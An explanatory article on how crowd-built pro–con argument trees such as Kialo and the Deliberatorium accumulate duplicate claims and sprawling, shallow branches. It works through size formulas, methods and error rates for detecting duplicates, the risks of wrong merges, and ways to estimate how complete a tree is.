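# Duplication, sprawl and shallow branches in crowd-built pro–con argument trees

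## What a crowd-built argument tree is and how its size is measured

An argument tree is a written debate in which every statement has a fixed place. The thesis, which is the claim being debated, is at the top. Below it are pros, which support it, and cons, which attack it. Each of these can have its own pros and cons, and so on. Since about 2007, a handful of websites have let large groups build such trees together, one short claim at a time, much as volunteers build Wikipedia. The two main ones are Kialo, a public debating site, and the Deliberatorium, a research system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

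AI has since given people another reason to study argument trees. Language models can write them far faster than people can read them. In AI debate, a proposed method for overseeing AI, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who sees only part of the tree of possible arguments. Crowds built argument trees before AI systems did, and those trees went wrong in ways that researchers have measured.

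### A tree of six claims

Suppose a town is arguing about bus fares. Four people reply to the thesis, and a fifth replies to one of them:

- Thesis: The city should make its buses free.
  - Pro: Free buses would draw people out of their cars.
  - Pro: Free travel would help residents who cannot afford a car.
  - Con: The city would lose money that it needs to run the buses.
    - Pro: Fares pay for a third of the bus service.
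  - Con: Many of the new riders would be people who now walk or cycle.

The claim that fares pay for a third of the service is a pro, but it counts against free buses because it supports the claim directly above it, which attacks the thesis. "Pro" and "con" describe only how a claim relates to the one directly above it, as Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019) note about Kialo's debates in *Who has the last word?* A claim helps the thesis if the path from it up to the thesis contains an even number of cons, including the claim itself, and hurts the thesis if the number is odd. If someone adds "A national grant would replace the lost fares" as a con under the lost-money claim, the path contains two cons, so the new claim helps the thesis. It does so only by removing an objection and gives no new reason to make the buses free.

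Small misplacements in an argument tree are easy to make and overlook. *GraphNLI* (Agarwal and Young, 2022) reproduces a real case from Kialo, where the thesis is that pregnant people should have the right to choose abortion. A pro argues that legal access improves women's health and safety, and a con under that pro argues that easy access encourages irresponsible behaviour. By the counting rule, the con counts against the thesis, as its author presumably intended. But it hardly answers the point about health and safety, and it arguably belongs one level higher, directly under the thesis.

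The structure is a tree rather than a web because every claim except the thesis replies to exactly one other claim. This restriction keeps the debate readable, but it leaves no single natural place for a point that bears on two claims.

### What the platforms were meant to cure

Large groups were arguing online long before either site existed, mostly in forums, comment threads and wikis. Mark Klein, the MIT researcher behind the Deliberatorium, thought these tools worked badly for the questions that most need many people's input, such as climate change. *The MIT Collaboratorium* (Klein, 2007) lists five faults in these tools.

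Most of the trouble starts with repetition, which Klein called a low signal-to-noise ratio. In a long thread nobody can easily check whether a point has already come up, so people keep posting small variants of it, and each variant makes the next check harder. Others keep a new idea to themselves because they assume someone has already posted it. Coverage is also unsystematic. With no overview and nobody in charge, users cannot tell which parts of a question the group has worked through. People also sort themselves into camps that read only their own side, which Klein called balkanization. Nothing holds anyone to a standard of argument, so forums get flame wars, and wikis get edit wars in which users try to win by deleting each other's text. Finally, a forum cannot show what the group as a whole now thinks.

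Klein later added two cases on the Management Innovation eXchange, a website for management ideas. Intel ran a forum on organisational health that drew 1,000 posts from 300 people. A team then spent more than 160 hours summarising the posts, and found so much repetition and so few usable ideas that many of the ideas in its report came from the team itself. Google asked for ideas about which charitable projects to fund and received 150,000, the vast majority of which were minor variants of simple suggestions. It had to recruit 3,000 employees to filter them.

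Klein picked these two cases and built the system they were meant to support. Neither case compares a forum with a tree on the same question, but they do make the complaint about repetition easy to believe. Chaudoin, Shapiro and Tingley (2017) later made a related complaint in *Revolutionizing Teaching and Research with a Structured Debate Platform*. They argued that a comment thread runs in one line, so participants struggle to engage with several arguments at once and the discussion stays shallow. They were also arguing for a remedy, Kialo.

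### The rules of the Deliberatorium and Kialo

Klein's remedy was to arrange a discussion by logic instead of by the order in which people posted. The system was first called Collaboratorium. According to Klein's MIT web page, *Mark Klein*, its development began in 2007 and it has had thousands of users.

A Deliberatorium map has four kinds of entry, which Klein took from an older notation for recording group decisions. An issue is a question, such as how to make personal transport more energy-efficient. An idea is one possible answer, such as hybrid cars. Pros and cons are arguments for or against an idea or another pro or con. The top of the map is therefore a question, and each idea under it works as a thesis with its own tree.

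The central rule is that each point appears once, in the place where it logically belongs. Contributors must split a paragraph into single points and attach each one to the right part of the map. Anyone who disagrees with a post must write a separate counter-argument and not weaken the original, a rule Klein calls "live and let live". Chat, anecdotes and requests for advice go into an ordinary discussion thread attached to each entry. Moderators check every new post before other users see it and publish it once it follows the rules, but they are not supposed to judge whether the argument is good.

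If people follow all these rules, most of the five faults should shrink. Gaps are easy to see because an issue with nothing under it looks empty. Opposing claims sit side by side, so each camp can at least see the other's case. Repeating a point gains nothing, because only new points change the map. Klein added votes on the ideas to address the hidden consensus. In 2007, before field trials such as one with 220 students in Naples, he called it an open question whether a crowd would do the work. Earlier online systems of this sort had involved about ten people on a task, and participants often found the mapping a burden.

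Kialo opened to the public in August 2017. It drops the issues and ideas and keeps a thesis with pros and cons, though a discussion can also start from several competing theses, such as the candidates in an election. Chaudoin and colleagues, who described the site that month, noted that a tree can have any number of levels. A reporter for UrbanDaddy found that claims could be at most 500 characters long and were supposed to make only one point each. Readers can also vote on a claim's impact, meaning how much it counts for or against the claim above it. Kialo Edu's *About Voting*, a help page for the classroom edition of the site, gives the scale as 0 (weakest) to 4 (strongest). Voting is off by default in new classroom discussions, so a tree may have no votes.

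Kialo Edu's *Marking a Claim for Review* lists eight marks that an editor can attach to a faulty claim, and these indicate what Kialo regards as a well-made one. Four concern the text: the claim lacks evidence, argues for nothing, is unclear, or is abusive. The other four concern the structure of the tree. They flag a claim that repeats another, has no logical connection to the claim above it, makes more than one point, or would fit better elsewhere. Kialo thus shares the Deliberatorium's principle of one point in one place, but it makes an exception for points that bear on several claims. An editor can show such a point in all the relevant places as a linked claim, which the site stores and updates as a single claim.

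In *Socratrees*, Jeuris (2018) described Kialo as probably the most popular tool of its kind. Its predecessors included Debategraph (2008), which draws a debate as a web that users explore piece by piece, and Argüman (2014), open-source software for mapping arguments.

### Level, depth, breadth, leaf and path

The level of a claim is the number of steps from the thesis to it. In the bus tree, the thesis is at level 0, its four replies are at level 1, and the claim about fares is at level 2. The depth of a tree is the level of its deepest claim, so the bus tree has depth 2. Breadth is the number of replies directly under one claim. In the bus tree, it is four for the thesis, one for the lost-money con, and zero for the rest. A claim with no replies is a leaf, and the bus tree has four. A path is the chain of claims from the thesis to one leaf, so a tree has as many paths as leaves. The longest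 path in the bus tree has three claims.

Boschi and colleagues use "level" and "depth" in these senses, while *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models* (2024) uses "depth" for the level of a single claim. Average breadth is informative only when leaves are excluded. If they are included, the average in any tree is just under one, because every claim except the thesis is a reply to another claim. The bus tree, for example, has five replies spread over six claims, an average of 0.83. Without the leaves, two claims remain, with an average of 2.5 replies each.

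To get a feeling for how fast trees grow, imagine a full one, in which every claim above the bottom level has b replies and the depth is d. Level 0 holds one claim, level 1 holds b, level 2 holds b × b, and level d holds b^d. The size of the tree is the sum

S = 1 + b + b^2 + … + b^d.

Multiplying by b moves every term up one place, so subtracting S from bS cancels everything except the two ends and leaves b^(d+1) − 1. Dividing by b − 1 gives

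S = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

When b = 1 the division fails, but the tree is then a single chain of d + 1 claims. Small values of b and d can produce a large tree. With four replies to each claim and a depth of six, the levels hold 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 claims, which makes 5,461 in all.

| Replies per claim (b) | Depth (d) | Claims in the tree | Leaves | Claims on one path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
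| 2 | 6 | 127 | 64 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 85 | 64 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5,461 | 4,096 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 19,531 | 15,625 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 21,845 | 16,384 | 8 |

Three quarters of the 5,461 claims are leaves, meaning nobody has replied to them. At fifteen seconds a claim, reading the whole tree would take almost 23 hours, and reading a single path would take less than two minutes. An extra reply per claim would make the tree more than three times as large without lengthening the path, while an extra level would quadruple the number of claims and add one claim to the path.

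No crowd builds a full tree, so the formula only gives a size to compare real trees against. A full tree with breadth 4 and depth 2 has 21 claims. The bus tree has the same depth and four replies under its thesis, but only six claims in total. When Boschi and colleagues gathered nearly all of Kialo's public debates in January 2020, the mean size was 204 claims and the median 68. A mean three times the median suggests many small trees and a few very large ones. The number of replies also changes with the level within a tree, so a debate can be crowded at the top and sparse a few levels down.

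### Four problems that feed one another

Trees far smaller than 5,461 claims already have three problems, each of which makes the others worse. They collect duplicates, which are claims that make the same point as another claim in the tree. They grow broader without limit, while many of their branches stay shallow. They also depend on moderation, the human work of checking, placing, relabelling, merging or rejecting contributions.

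When a thesis already has sixty replies, few people will read them all before adding their own, so the next reply may well be a duplicate that widens the tree further. Klein warned in 2007 that the sheer volume of posts could hide the redundancy in them. Duplicates in turn keep branches shallow. If the same point appears in three places, the people who would have answered it reply to different copies, producing three short exchanges where there might have been one long one. A duplicate can also make a branch look deeper without adding an argument, as when it merely rewords the claim above it. Kialo Edu's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims* counts such rewordings as duplicates because it defines a duplicate as any claim that serves the same argumentative purpose as another.

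A shallow branch gives people a reason to post elsewhere. Klein expected users to put their claims where the most readers would see them, and hoped this would bring scattered discussions together. The same incentive leads users to add claims where the tree is already crowded. *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models* assumes this imbalance. It collected Kialo claims for training a language model from no more than seven steps below the thesis, on the grounds that users had explored and refined the upper part of the tree more.

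Moderators are supposed to keep these problems in check, and each one adds to their work. To recognise a duplicate, a moderator has to know what else is in the tree, and in a tree of 5,461 claims, a new claim could duplicate any of them. Klein listed the risk that editors would miss problems in a map that had grown too large. Whatever they miss stays in the tree, and moderators have to check the next claim against that too.

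## Why the same claim appears many times, and how duplicates are found

Suppose a visitor to the bus debate wants to post that free travel would leave a hole in the transport budget. The tree already contains that point, in the con about losing money the city needs to run the buses. To avoid a duplicate, the visitor has to find the existing con, recognise it as the same point, and be able to reuse it where they wanted to post. People can fail at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different remedy.

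### Search, wording and the one-parent rule

Finding an existing claim gets harder as the tree grows. Someone who reads 60 random claims has a 30% chance of seeing any particular one in a tree of 200, but only a 3% chance in a tree of 2,000. Real visitors do better because they go to the likely branch or search by keyword, although a search for "budget" won't find a claim about lost fares. A moderator who tidies up later has a harder task, because they have to see both copies to notice a duplicate. If they read 60 random claims out of 2,000, there is less than a 0.1% chance that both copies are among them.

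Kialo has worked on this problem since its launch. In 2017 Chaudoin and colleagues listed automatic flagging of possibly redundant claims among the site's features. In Kialo Edu, the classroom edition, a list of the existing claims with the most similar text appears under the box as a user types. The user can open any of them in a new tab, or place one in the new spot instead of writing another. Kialo Edu warns that the list is not exhaustive and tells users to look around the discussion too, especially if it is large, although looking around works worst in large discussions.

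Search does not help a visitor who sees the existing claim but does not recognise it as the same as their own. Sometimes the two versions use different words. Sometimes people divide the subject differently, which Klein expected to produce competing maps of the same subject. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, give the example of five reasons, from a standard research dataset, for making routine child vaccination compulsory. The reasons are that vaccines are effective, save lives, protect other people, stop diseases from spreading and spare children preventable illness. Some of these are outcomes and others are ways of reaching them, so they overlap even though no two are paraphrases. An annotator asked to reduce the list to its distinct ideas kept only two.

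The remaining cause is the shape of the tree. Each claim replies to exactly one other claim, so a premise that matters in five branches must appear five times. If the premise has twelve replies of its own and people want the full exchange in every branch, the tree needs 65 claims instead of 13. Each copy belongs where it appears, and the person who posted it may know exactly where the original is.

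### What linked claims fix and what they complicate

Linked claims remove the need for these forced copies. Kialo's *Moving/Linking a Claim* explains that a claim's replies are linked along with it, so an edit to any claim underneath appears everywhere. Deleting a linked claim in one place leaves it in the others. A claim copied into a separate discussion becomes an independent text, so later edits to the copy do not change the original.

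There seems to be no published count of linked claims on Kialo, but there is indirect evidence in one dataset. *From Construction to Application* (Sahitaj, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2024) describes 5,687 English-language Kialo discussions with 636,213 claims and 725,868 pro or con relations. A strict tree has one fewer relation than it has claims, so these discussions should have at most 630,526 relations, over 95,000 fewer than they do. Linked claims would produce such a surplus, but the totals alone are not enough to establish that they caused it.

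Linking also shows readers which arguments depend on the same premise. If three pros rest on one premise and each has a separate copy of it, a reader may think the thesis has three independent supports. With a linked claim, the reader can see that a successful attack on the premise would weaken all three.

Everything under a linked claim appears wherever the claim does, including replies that are relevant in only one place. In the bus tree, the claim that fares pay for a third of the service is a pro under the lost-money con. An editor could reasonably also link it as a con under a pro such as "Collecting fares costs more than it brings in." A reply that the figure is ten years old fits in both places, because it challenges whether the claim is true. A reply that a national grant would replace the lost fares is a good answer under the lost-money con, but it is irrelevant in the other branch,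 because a grant has no bearing on whether fare collection pays for itself.

The grant reply is compatible with the figure and counts only against the conclusion drawn from it. A Kialo tree has no place for a reply to the step between two claims, so contributors attach such replies to one claim or the other. Here they can attach the grant claim one level higher, directly under the lost-money con, so that it doesn't follow the fares claim to other places. But to do this they have to know that the fares claim is linked and think about a branch they may never have read. When a claim is copied into another discussion, all its replies are copied too, and Kialo advises users to check first whether those replies suit the new location. The same check makes sense before linking a claim, and again whenever a linked claim gets a new reply.

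Impact votes have a similar problem. The fares figure might count heavily against the idea that fare collection loses money but much less in favour of the idea that free buses would ruin the service, so a single score cannot describe its impact on both.

### How repeats distort a tally

Suppose the visitor posts the budget claim without noticing the existing one. The table shows only the direct replies to the thesis, with invented average impact votes on Kialo's scale from 0 to 4.

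| Reply to "The city should make its buses free" | Side | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Free buses would draw people out of their cars | Pro | 3.0 |
| Free travel would help residents who cannot afford a car | Pro | 2.5 |
| The city would lose money that it needs to run the buses | Con | 2.5 |
| Free travel would leave a hole in the transport budget | Con | 2.5 |
| Many of the new riders would be people who now walk or cycle | Con | 1.5 |

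Counting claims gives three cons and two pros, and adding up their impact scores gives 6.5 against and 5.5 in favour. But two of the cons make the same point. If an editor merges them, there are two claims on each side, and the scores become 4.0 against and 5.5 in favour. The balance of scores reverses even though nobody has added an argument or changed a vote. Voting does not prevent this, because voters judge each claim separately and the second version of a strong point is as strong as the first.

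Repeats also mislead a reader who ignores numbers and checks only whether each objection has an answer. Suppose someone posts the national-grant reply under the lost-money con, and someone else answers the con about walkers and cyclists. Both distinct objections now have an answer, but the hole-in-the-budget con still has none, because the grant reply's author saw only the other copy. Under the rule that an objection stands until somebody answers it, free buses fail because of a point that someone has already answered under the con directly above. Opponents could exploit this by restating the point each time a supporter answers it.

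Klein warned in 2007 that users might "stack the deck" with several posts that make the same point, and proposed search tools to flag very similar posts in the same part of the map. Such a tool would catch the two budget cons, which are next to each other, but it would miss copies in distant branches, which a moderator is also less likely to notice.

### Repeats worth keeping, and claims that only look alike

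Repetition can also show how many people share a concern. If forty people independently raise the budget and two raise the effect on walking, a council would probably want to know. Key point analysis, a research task that condenses many arguments into a short list of key points, includes each point's prevalence, meaning how many of the arguments make it. A tree in which each point appears only once loses this information. Impact votes do not recover it, because they measure how strong readers think a point is, not how many people would have raised it unprompted.

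The number of times a point is repeated is a poor measure of how many people hold it. One person can post the same point five times, and others stay silent when they see that somebody has already made theirs. It is better to show the point once and keep the original contributions attached to it. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes BCause, a discussion system that does something close to this. It groups related arguments without deleting any, and users can set the number of groups from two to eight depending on how much detail they want. This keeps the evidence of how often people raised a point, but anyone who wants more than the groups still has to read the repeats.

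Other apparent repeats are separate arguments. "Free buses would be unfair to taxpayers who never ride them" and "Free buses would be unfair to taxi drivers who lose their customers" share most of their words, but the first is about who pays and the second is about competition, so answering one doesn't answer the other. To tell such pairs from real duplicates, people need some idea of what makes two points the same. Kialo Edu's duplicate mark covers even a claim that only partly repeats another.

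Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, offer a much stricter definition. They treat an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Two arguments are equivalent if they have the same premises and the same conclusion, allowing for statements that differ in wording but are true in exactly the same circumstances. Their example is "John is Susan's brother" and "Susan is John's sister", which works as long as John is male and Susan female. For arguments that overlap only in part, they use a score:

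similarity = σ × (shared premises ÷ all distinct premises) + (1 − σ) × (shared consequences ÷ all distinct consequences).

The consequences are a finite list of statements that follow from each conclusion, and σ is the weight given to the premises, from 0 to 1. Suppose two people argue that the city cannot afford free buses because fares pay for a third of the service. One adds that the council has no reserves, and the other adds that a national grant is about to end. The arguments share one of three distinct premises, and their conclusions are identical. With σ at one half, their similarity is ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 1, or about 0.67. Only equivalent arguments score 1. A moderator would have good reason to keep these two separate, because the reserves and the grant need different answers.

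The definition is clear but hard to apply to a one-sentence claim, because most of the premises are unstated. A person or a language model has to supply them, and different choices will give different scores.

The measured rate of matching arguments can vary several-fold depending on how similar two arguments must be to count as the same. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared the supporting arguments in essays by people and by language models. It found a match rate of 9.7% when only equivalent arguments counted as matches, and 43.8% when strong overlap also counted. A duplicate rate for an argument tree would mean little without the standard used to identify duplicates.

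### From embeddings to a human decision

Software that looks for duplicates in a large tree usually works in stages, starting with cheap comparisons and leaving expensive ones for the pairs that survive. The first stage turns each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is their cosine similarity:

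cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom removes the effect of their lengths as vectors, so that only direction matters. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and the score falls as their directions diverge. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) uses this score to measure repetition in model debates, by finding the earlier argument closest to each new one.

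In the second stage, the software retrieves each claim's nearest neighbours, say the 20 claims with the highest cosine similarity. In a tree of 2,000 claims, this leaves at most 40,000 pairs for closer study, but a true duplicate that ranks 21st is permanently excluded. That can easily happen when two people make the same point in very different words, and human readers miss these duplicates too.

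Next, a stronger model reads both claims in each remaining pair and judges whether they make the same point. It should also get the claims directly above them, since "This would cost too much" means something different under a proposal for free buses than under one for a new tram line. Even with both texts, a model can still misjudge the pair. Heldring and Torres had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the logical overlap between one argument and two others. It scored an argument from an unrelated field higher than the one on the same topic, which a human would have picked. The unrelated argument shared little more than the abstract idea that something was necessary.

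A person, usually one of the moderators who merge claims by hand, reviews possible duplicates last. The screen should offer more options than "duplicate" or "not duplicate", because each cause of duplication has a different remedy. If two people posted the same point under the same parent claim without seeing each other's version, the moderator can merge the two. If the point belongs in both places, the moderator can link it. If the claims only look alike, rewording one may save the next moderator from checking them again.

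### Two million pairs

All these stages are used because there are so many possible pairs. In a tree of n claims, each claim can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. A tree of 2,000 claims has 1,999,000 pairs.

Suppose 200 of these pairs are true duplicates, and a model catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. These rates are illustrative, not measured. The model finds 190 duplicates, but it also flags about 2,000 of the 1,998,800 pairs that are not duplicates. Fewer than one in eleven flagged pairs is a duplicate, and a moderator who spends a minute on each would need about 36 hours to check them all. For half of the flagged pairs to be duplicates, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 of the non-duplicates.

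The table compares this case with a tree twice as large and with a search limited to near neighbours. The last row assumes that ten true duplicates drop out at the neighbour stage. It also assumes a false-alarm rate of 2%, twenty times as high, because near neighbours are the hardest pairs to tell apart.

| What the model compares | Pairs | True duplicates | Found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
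|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair in a tree of 2,000 claims | 1,999,000 | 200 | 190 | about 2,000 | 9% |
| Every pair in a tree of 4,000 claims | 7,998,000 | 400 | 380 | about 8,000 | 5% |
| Near neighbours in the tree of 2,000 | 40,000 | 190 | about 180 | about 800 | 18% |

If duplicates grow in proportion to claims, doubling the number of claims in a tree doubles the duplicates but quadruples the pairs to compare, and so the false alarms. Comparing each claim only with its near neighbours cuts the pairs from two million to 40,000, but proportionally it reduces false alarms much less.

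A count of duplicate pairs can also exaggerate the problem, because a point that appears five times makes ten pairs but only four surplus claims. A full clean-up of 200 duplicate pairs would remove 200 claims if the pairs came from 200 points that each appear twice, but only 80 if they came from 20 points that each appear five times.

Checking each claim as it arrives, as Kialo does, takes just as many comparisons. The second claim needs one, the third needs two, and by the 2,000th the total is again 1,999,000. At the same illustrative error rate, there are still about 2,000 false alarms, but they are spread out, averaging one per new claim. A writer can dismiss one bad suggestion in seconds and knows better than any moderator what the claim is meant to say. But the writer has just finished writing the claim and may not want to hear that someone else has already made it.

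### How accurate current systems are

Published tests do not directly measure how well models find duplicate claims. In the closest ones, models judge how similar two arguments are or match arguments to key points.

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which models sort pairs of arguments into high similarity, some similarity, no similarity or different topics. The scores are macro F1, which gives each of the four labels equal weight. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers for a label that are right, with recall, the share of the true cases it finds. GPT-4.1, without special training, scored 0.441. The best result was 0.636, from a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on examples from the same dataset. The same model scored 0.468 when trained on the benchmark's other tasks instead. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty is in learning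 where a particular group of annotators put the line between "some" and "high". The newest models tested date from 2025, so the scores are a lower bound on what models can do now.

Models do better on a yes-or-no question. In *ArgCMV*, Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan (2025) had two OpenAI models decide whether a key point matches an argument in ArgKP21, the dataset that contains the vaccination list. GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.836, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.788.

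GPT-4o's score of 0.836 on ArgKP21 is a poor guide to how many false alarms it would raise in a tree, where matches are much rarer. The published totals for ArgKP21 imply that nearly one pair in five is a match, compared with about one in 10,000 in the imaginary tree of 2,000 claims. If GPT-4o's precision and recall on the matches were equal, it wrongly accepted around 3.6% of the non-matching pairs, far above the 0.1% in the worked example. At a rate of 3.6%, comparing every pair in the tree would yield some 72,000 false alarms. This is only a rough estimate, because pairs in ArgKP21 always share a topic and a side, while most pairs in a tree are further apart.

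The benchmark has its own faults, so the score may be too high or too low. Shi and Cocarascu had annotators check the three topics in its test set. For each key point, the annotators picked out which of the arguments assigned to it really made that point. Only 68% did, compared with 86% in groups that the language model Qwen3-235B made from the same arguments. In one topic, about two thirds of the arguments that the dataset listed as fitting no key point did fit one. Some of the answers counted as GPT-4o's errors may therefore be correct.

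The same check found many duplicates in the list of key points. Annotators judged that 52.5% of the official key points were enough to cover every distinct idea, so the rest were redundant. Expert debaters had written these key points for each topic, without drawing them from the arguments in the dataset. For Qwen3-235B's key points, the figure was 95%. Only one annotator did the grouping test for each topic, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but individual judgment is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A crowd that builds a tree over several months will probably repeat itself as well, since experts did so this often in a list that fits on one page.

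People do not fully agree on these judgements either. Gurjar and colleagues used GPT-4o to match key points to arguments in their own dataset, which uses longer arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and two of them checked samples of the matches. One put the precision at 82% and the other at 92%. On the arguments both had read, their agreement was about 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Such disagreement limits how consistently any detector can be judged correct.

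Estimating how repetitive a set of statements is is easier than identifying which ones repeat each other. In *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues (2025) had a language model count the distinct statements in sets of argument summaries and averaged the counts over ten runs. The resulting redundancy scores correlated with human scores at up to 0.85, while the four human judges' scores correlated with each other at 0.72 on average. A platform could use such a score to find branches that need cleaning, even if moderators still made every decision about individual claims.

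There seems to be no published figure for the share of claims in a finished Kialo or Deliberatorium tree that repeat another claim, although complaints about repetition and tools to prevent it are easy to find. A random sample of claim pairs would be almost useless for measuring this, since 10,000 pairs might contain a single duplicate. Researchers would have to start from near neighbours and then estimate how many duplicates that search had missed. They would also need the claims that moderators had already removed, because a tree with few duplicates could mean either that contributors rarely repeat claims or that moderators deleted many repeats.

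### What a wrong merge loses

The vaccination list also shows how a reasonable merge can go wrong. The annotator folded "protects others" into "saves lives" because protecting others is a way of saving lives. That is a fair summary of the benefits of vaccines, but the thesis is that vaccination should be mandatory. A critic could reply that parents are entitled to decide which risks their own child takes. This reply has some force against the claim that vaccination saves the lives of the children who receive it, but much less against the claim that it protects other people's children, which is a standard reason for making anything compulsory. After the merge, the reply appears to answer both claims because the tree no longer includes the one about protecting others.

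Contributors may find it hard to repair the damage. Someone who reposts the missing point will see "saves lives" among the possible duplicates, or a moderator will reject the new claim as a repeat. If replies to the lost claim move to the surviving one, some will look irrelevant there, and another moderator may delete them.

Wrong merges can also spread from one pair to the next. "Free buses would cost too much" is close to "The city would have to cut other services to pay for free buses", which is close to "Libraries would close." The first and last claims make different points, but software that merges every flagged pair will put all three together because the middle claim connects them. The summarisation system that Altemeyer and colleagues built reduces this risk by combining two groups only when their members match closely enough on average, so one close pair is not enough to join two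 groups.

A missed duplicate does less lasting harm than a wrong merge. It clutters the tree and distorts tallies, but someone can still merge the two versions later. How sure a moderator should be before merging depends on how these harms compare. Let p be the probability that two claims are true duplicates, B the benefit of a correct merge and C the harm of a wrong one. Merging is worthwhile only if pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). If a wrong merge does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the moderator should be more than 90% sure. In the worked example, a pair flagged by the model has only about a 9% chance of being a true duplicate, so software that merged every flagged pair automatically would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

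Making merges easy to undo lowers C, so a moderator needs less certainty before merging. The site could keep the wording of both claims, record which claim each reply came from, and let any contributor ask for a split. A moderator could then merge the two budget cons and separate them again if someone pointed out that one was about the bus company's income and the other about the council's.

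## Why breadth has no natural limit, and what a partial reader sees

Even a moderator who caught every duplicate could not keep the bus debate short. Merging the two budget cons removes one claim from the list under the thesis, but the following week people may add claims about air quality, vandalism, the school run and drivers' workload. These would make the list longer than it was before the merge, without repeating a claim or breaking a rule.

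### Why lists of replies keep growing

Writing a new claim takes very little effort. If someone spends two minutes writing one and 500 people later spend fifteen seconds each reading it, the readers together spend just over two hours, about sixty times as long as the author. Posting is also easiest at the top of the tree, because a person has to read only the thesis to reply to it, while replying sensibly to a claim at level 5 requires reading the six claims on the path down to it.

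Kialo's *Suggesting Claims* explains that people without editing rights can only suggest a claim, which an owner or administrator has to accept before it becomes a regular one. But this review is meant to control quality, and none of the eight marks that an editor can attach to a faulty claim means that the list of claims is already long enough.

A rule for when a list of arguments is complete would be hard to write. Reasons for and against free buses, unlike a country's provinces, have no official list to check against, so an editor who declared the debate finished would be guessing.

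The rule of one point per claim also makes lists longer. "Free travel would help residents who cannot afford a car" could become separate claims about students, pensioners, jobseekers and people whose disability stops them from driving. These are not duplicates, because a critic could answer the one about pensioners by pointing out that they already travel free. A contributor could then split the claim about pensioners further. *Dialog-Based Online Argumentation*, by Krauthoff, Meter and Mauve, describes a field test of the discussion system D-BAS. The organisers stepped in three times to split a contribution, once because it gave several reasons that others needed to answer separately. The software also offered to split statements containing the word "and", but six times a user chose the wrong option and ended up with two meaningless fragments.

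An editor can turn some breadth into depth by putting specific claims under general ones. If 64 replies fall into eight groups of eight, a reader can go through the eight general claims and then the eight replies in one group, or 16 claims instead of 64. But someone has to write the general claims and sort each new reply, and nothing prevents the list of general claims from growing too.

Claims that many people see probably attract more replies. For *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates*, Young and colleagues collected 1,056 Kialo debates, almost all of the site's public debates up to March 2019. They studied 4,365 trees with at least ten claims each. Most of these trees must be pieces of larger debates that split when the researchers removed faulty entries. The claim at the top of a tree had 7.34 replies on average. The published averages imply that the other claims had about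 0.74 each, a tenth as many. The longest list of replies had 58.

Visibility is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Claims at the top are older, so people have had longer to answer them, and they are usually more general, which leaves more to say. Excluding trees with fewer than ten claims also biases the sample towards trees with many replies at the top.

Some people may post only to correct the balance of pros and cons. *#380 GHC2021* is a mailing-list thread from the GHC Steering Committee, which oversees the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. One member pointed out that if eight of them liked a proposal and three disliked it for different reasons, Kialo would show three cons and no pros. The eight could naturally fix this by posting pros, even if they had nothing to add. Another member answered that Kialo was for mapping arguments, not counting supporters, and switched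 on impact votes.

### Whether 2,000 arguments are nearly all of them

The latest easily found totals for Kialo date from July 2023, when the site reported more than 18,000 public debates, 720,000 claims and a million votes. That is about 40 claims per debate, compared with a mean of 204 in the January 2020 crawl. Debate sizes vary widely. The 5,687 discussions that Sahitaj and colleagues described averaged 112 claims each, and if all of them were among the 18,000, the remaining debates would average only about seven. This figure is rough because the two counts come from different dates, but it suggests that most Kialo debates are too small to have a problem with breadth.

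Errikos Pitsos, Kialo's founder, said in 2018 that once a debate has more than 2,000 unique arguments, it is hard to find one that is missing. This is plausible, but it can be true even when the tree is far from complete.

A hypothetical debate about free buses has 11,000 possible points. A thousand are familiar and account for nine in ten contributions. The other 10,000 are rare and account for the rest. Within each group, every point is equally likely to come up. After about 10,500 contributions, the crowd will have made all the familiar points and about 1,000 of the rare ones. A visitor who thinks of an argument then has a 91% chance of finding it in the tree. Pitsos would be right about that visitor, but about 9,000 points would still be missing.

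The numbers are invented, but the same gap appears whenever some points occur to people much more often than others. A visitor tests the tree with whatever comes to mind, usually a familiar point. The figure of 2,000 is also arbitrary. A debate about one bus stop might run out of points long before that, though one about the existence of God might not.

### Estimating how much a list still lacks

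How often people repeat each other is a better guide to completeness than the size of the tree. Suppose 100 people each write down one argument about free buses without seeing anyone else's, and 20 of them make a point that nobody else made. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next person makes a new point is

n₁/n = 20/100 = 0.2,

where n is the number of contributions and n₁ is the number of points that came up exactly once.

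Of the 100 contributions, 20 make a point that none of the other 99 makes. A contribution picked at random therefore has a 20% chance of being new to the rest. The 101st person is in almost the same position, so their contribution has about a 20% chance of being new. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) turns this leave-one-out argument into a general theorem.

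Good (1953) published the formula in *The population frequencies of species* and credited it to Alan Turing, who had suggested it to him several years earlier. It soon became a tool for ecologists. If a naturalist has caught many species only once, there are probably more to find.

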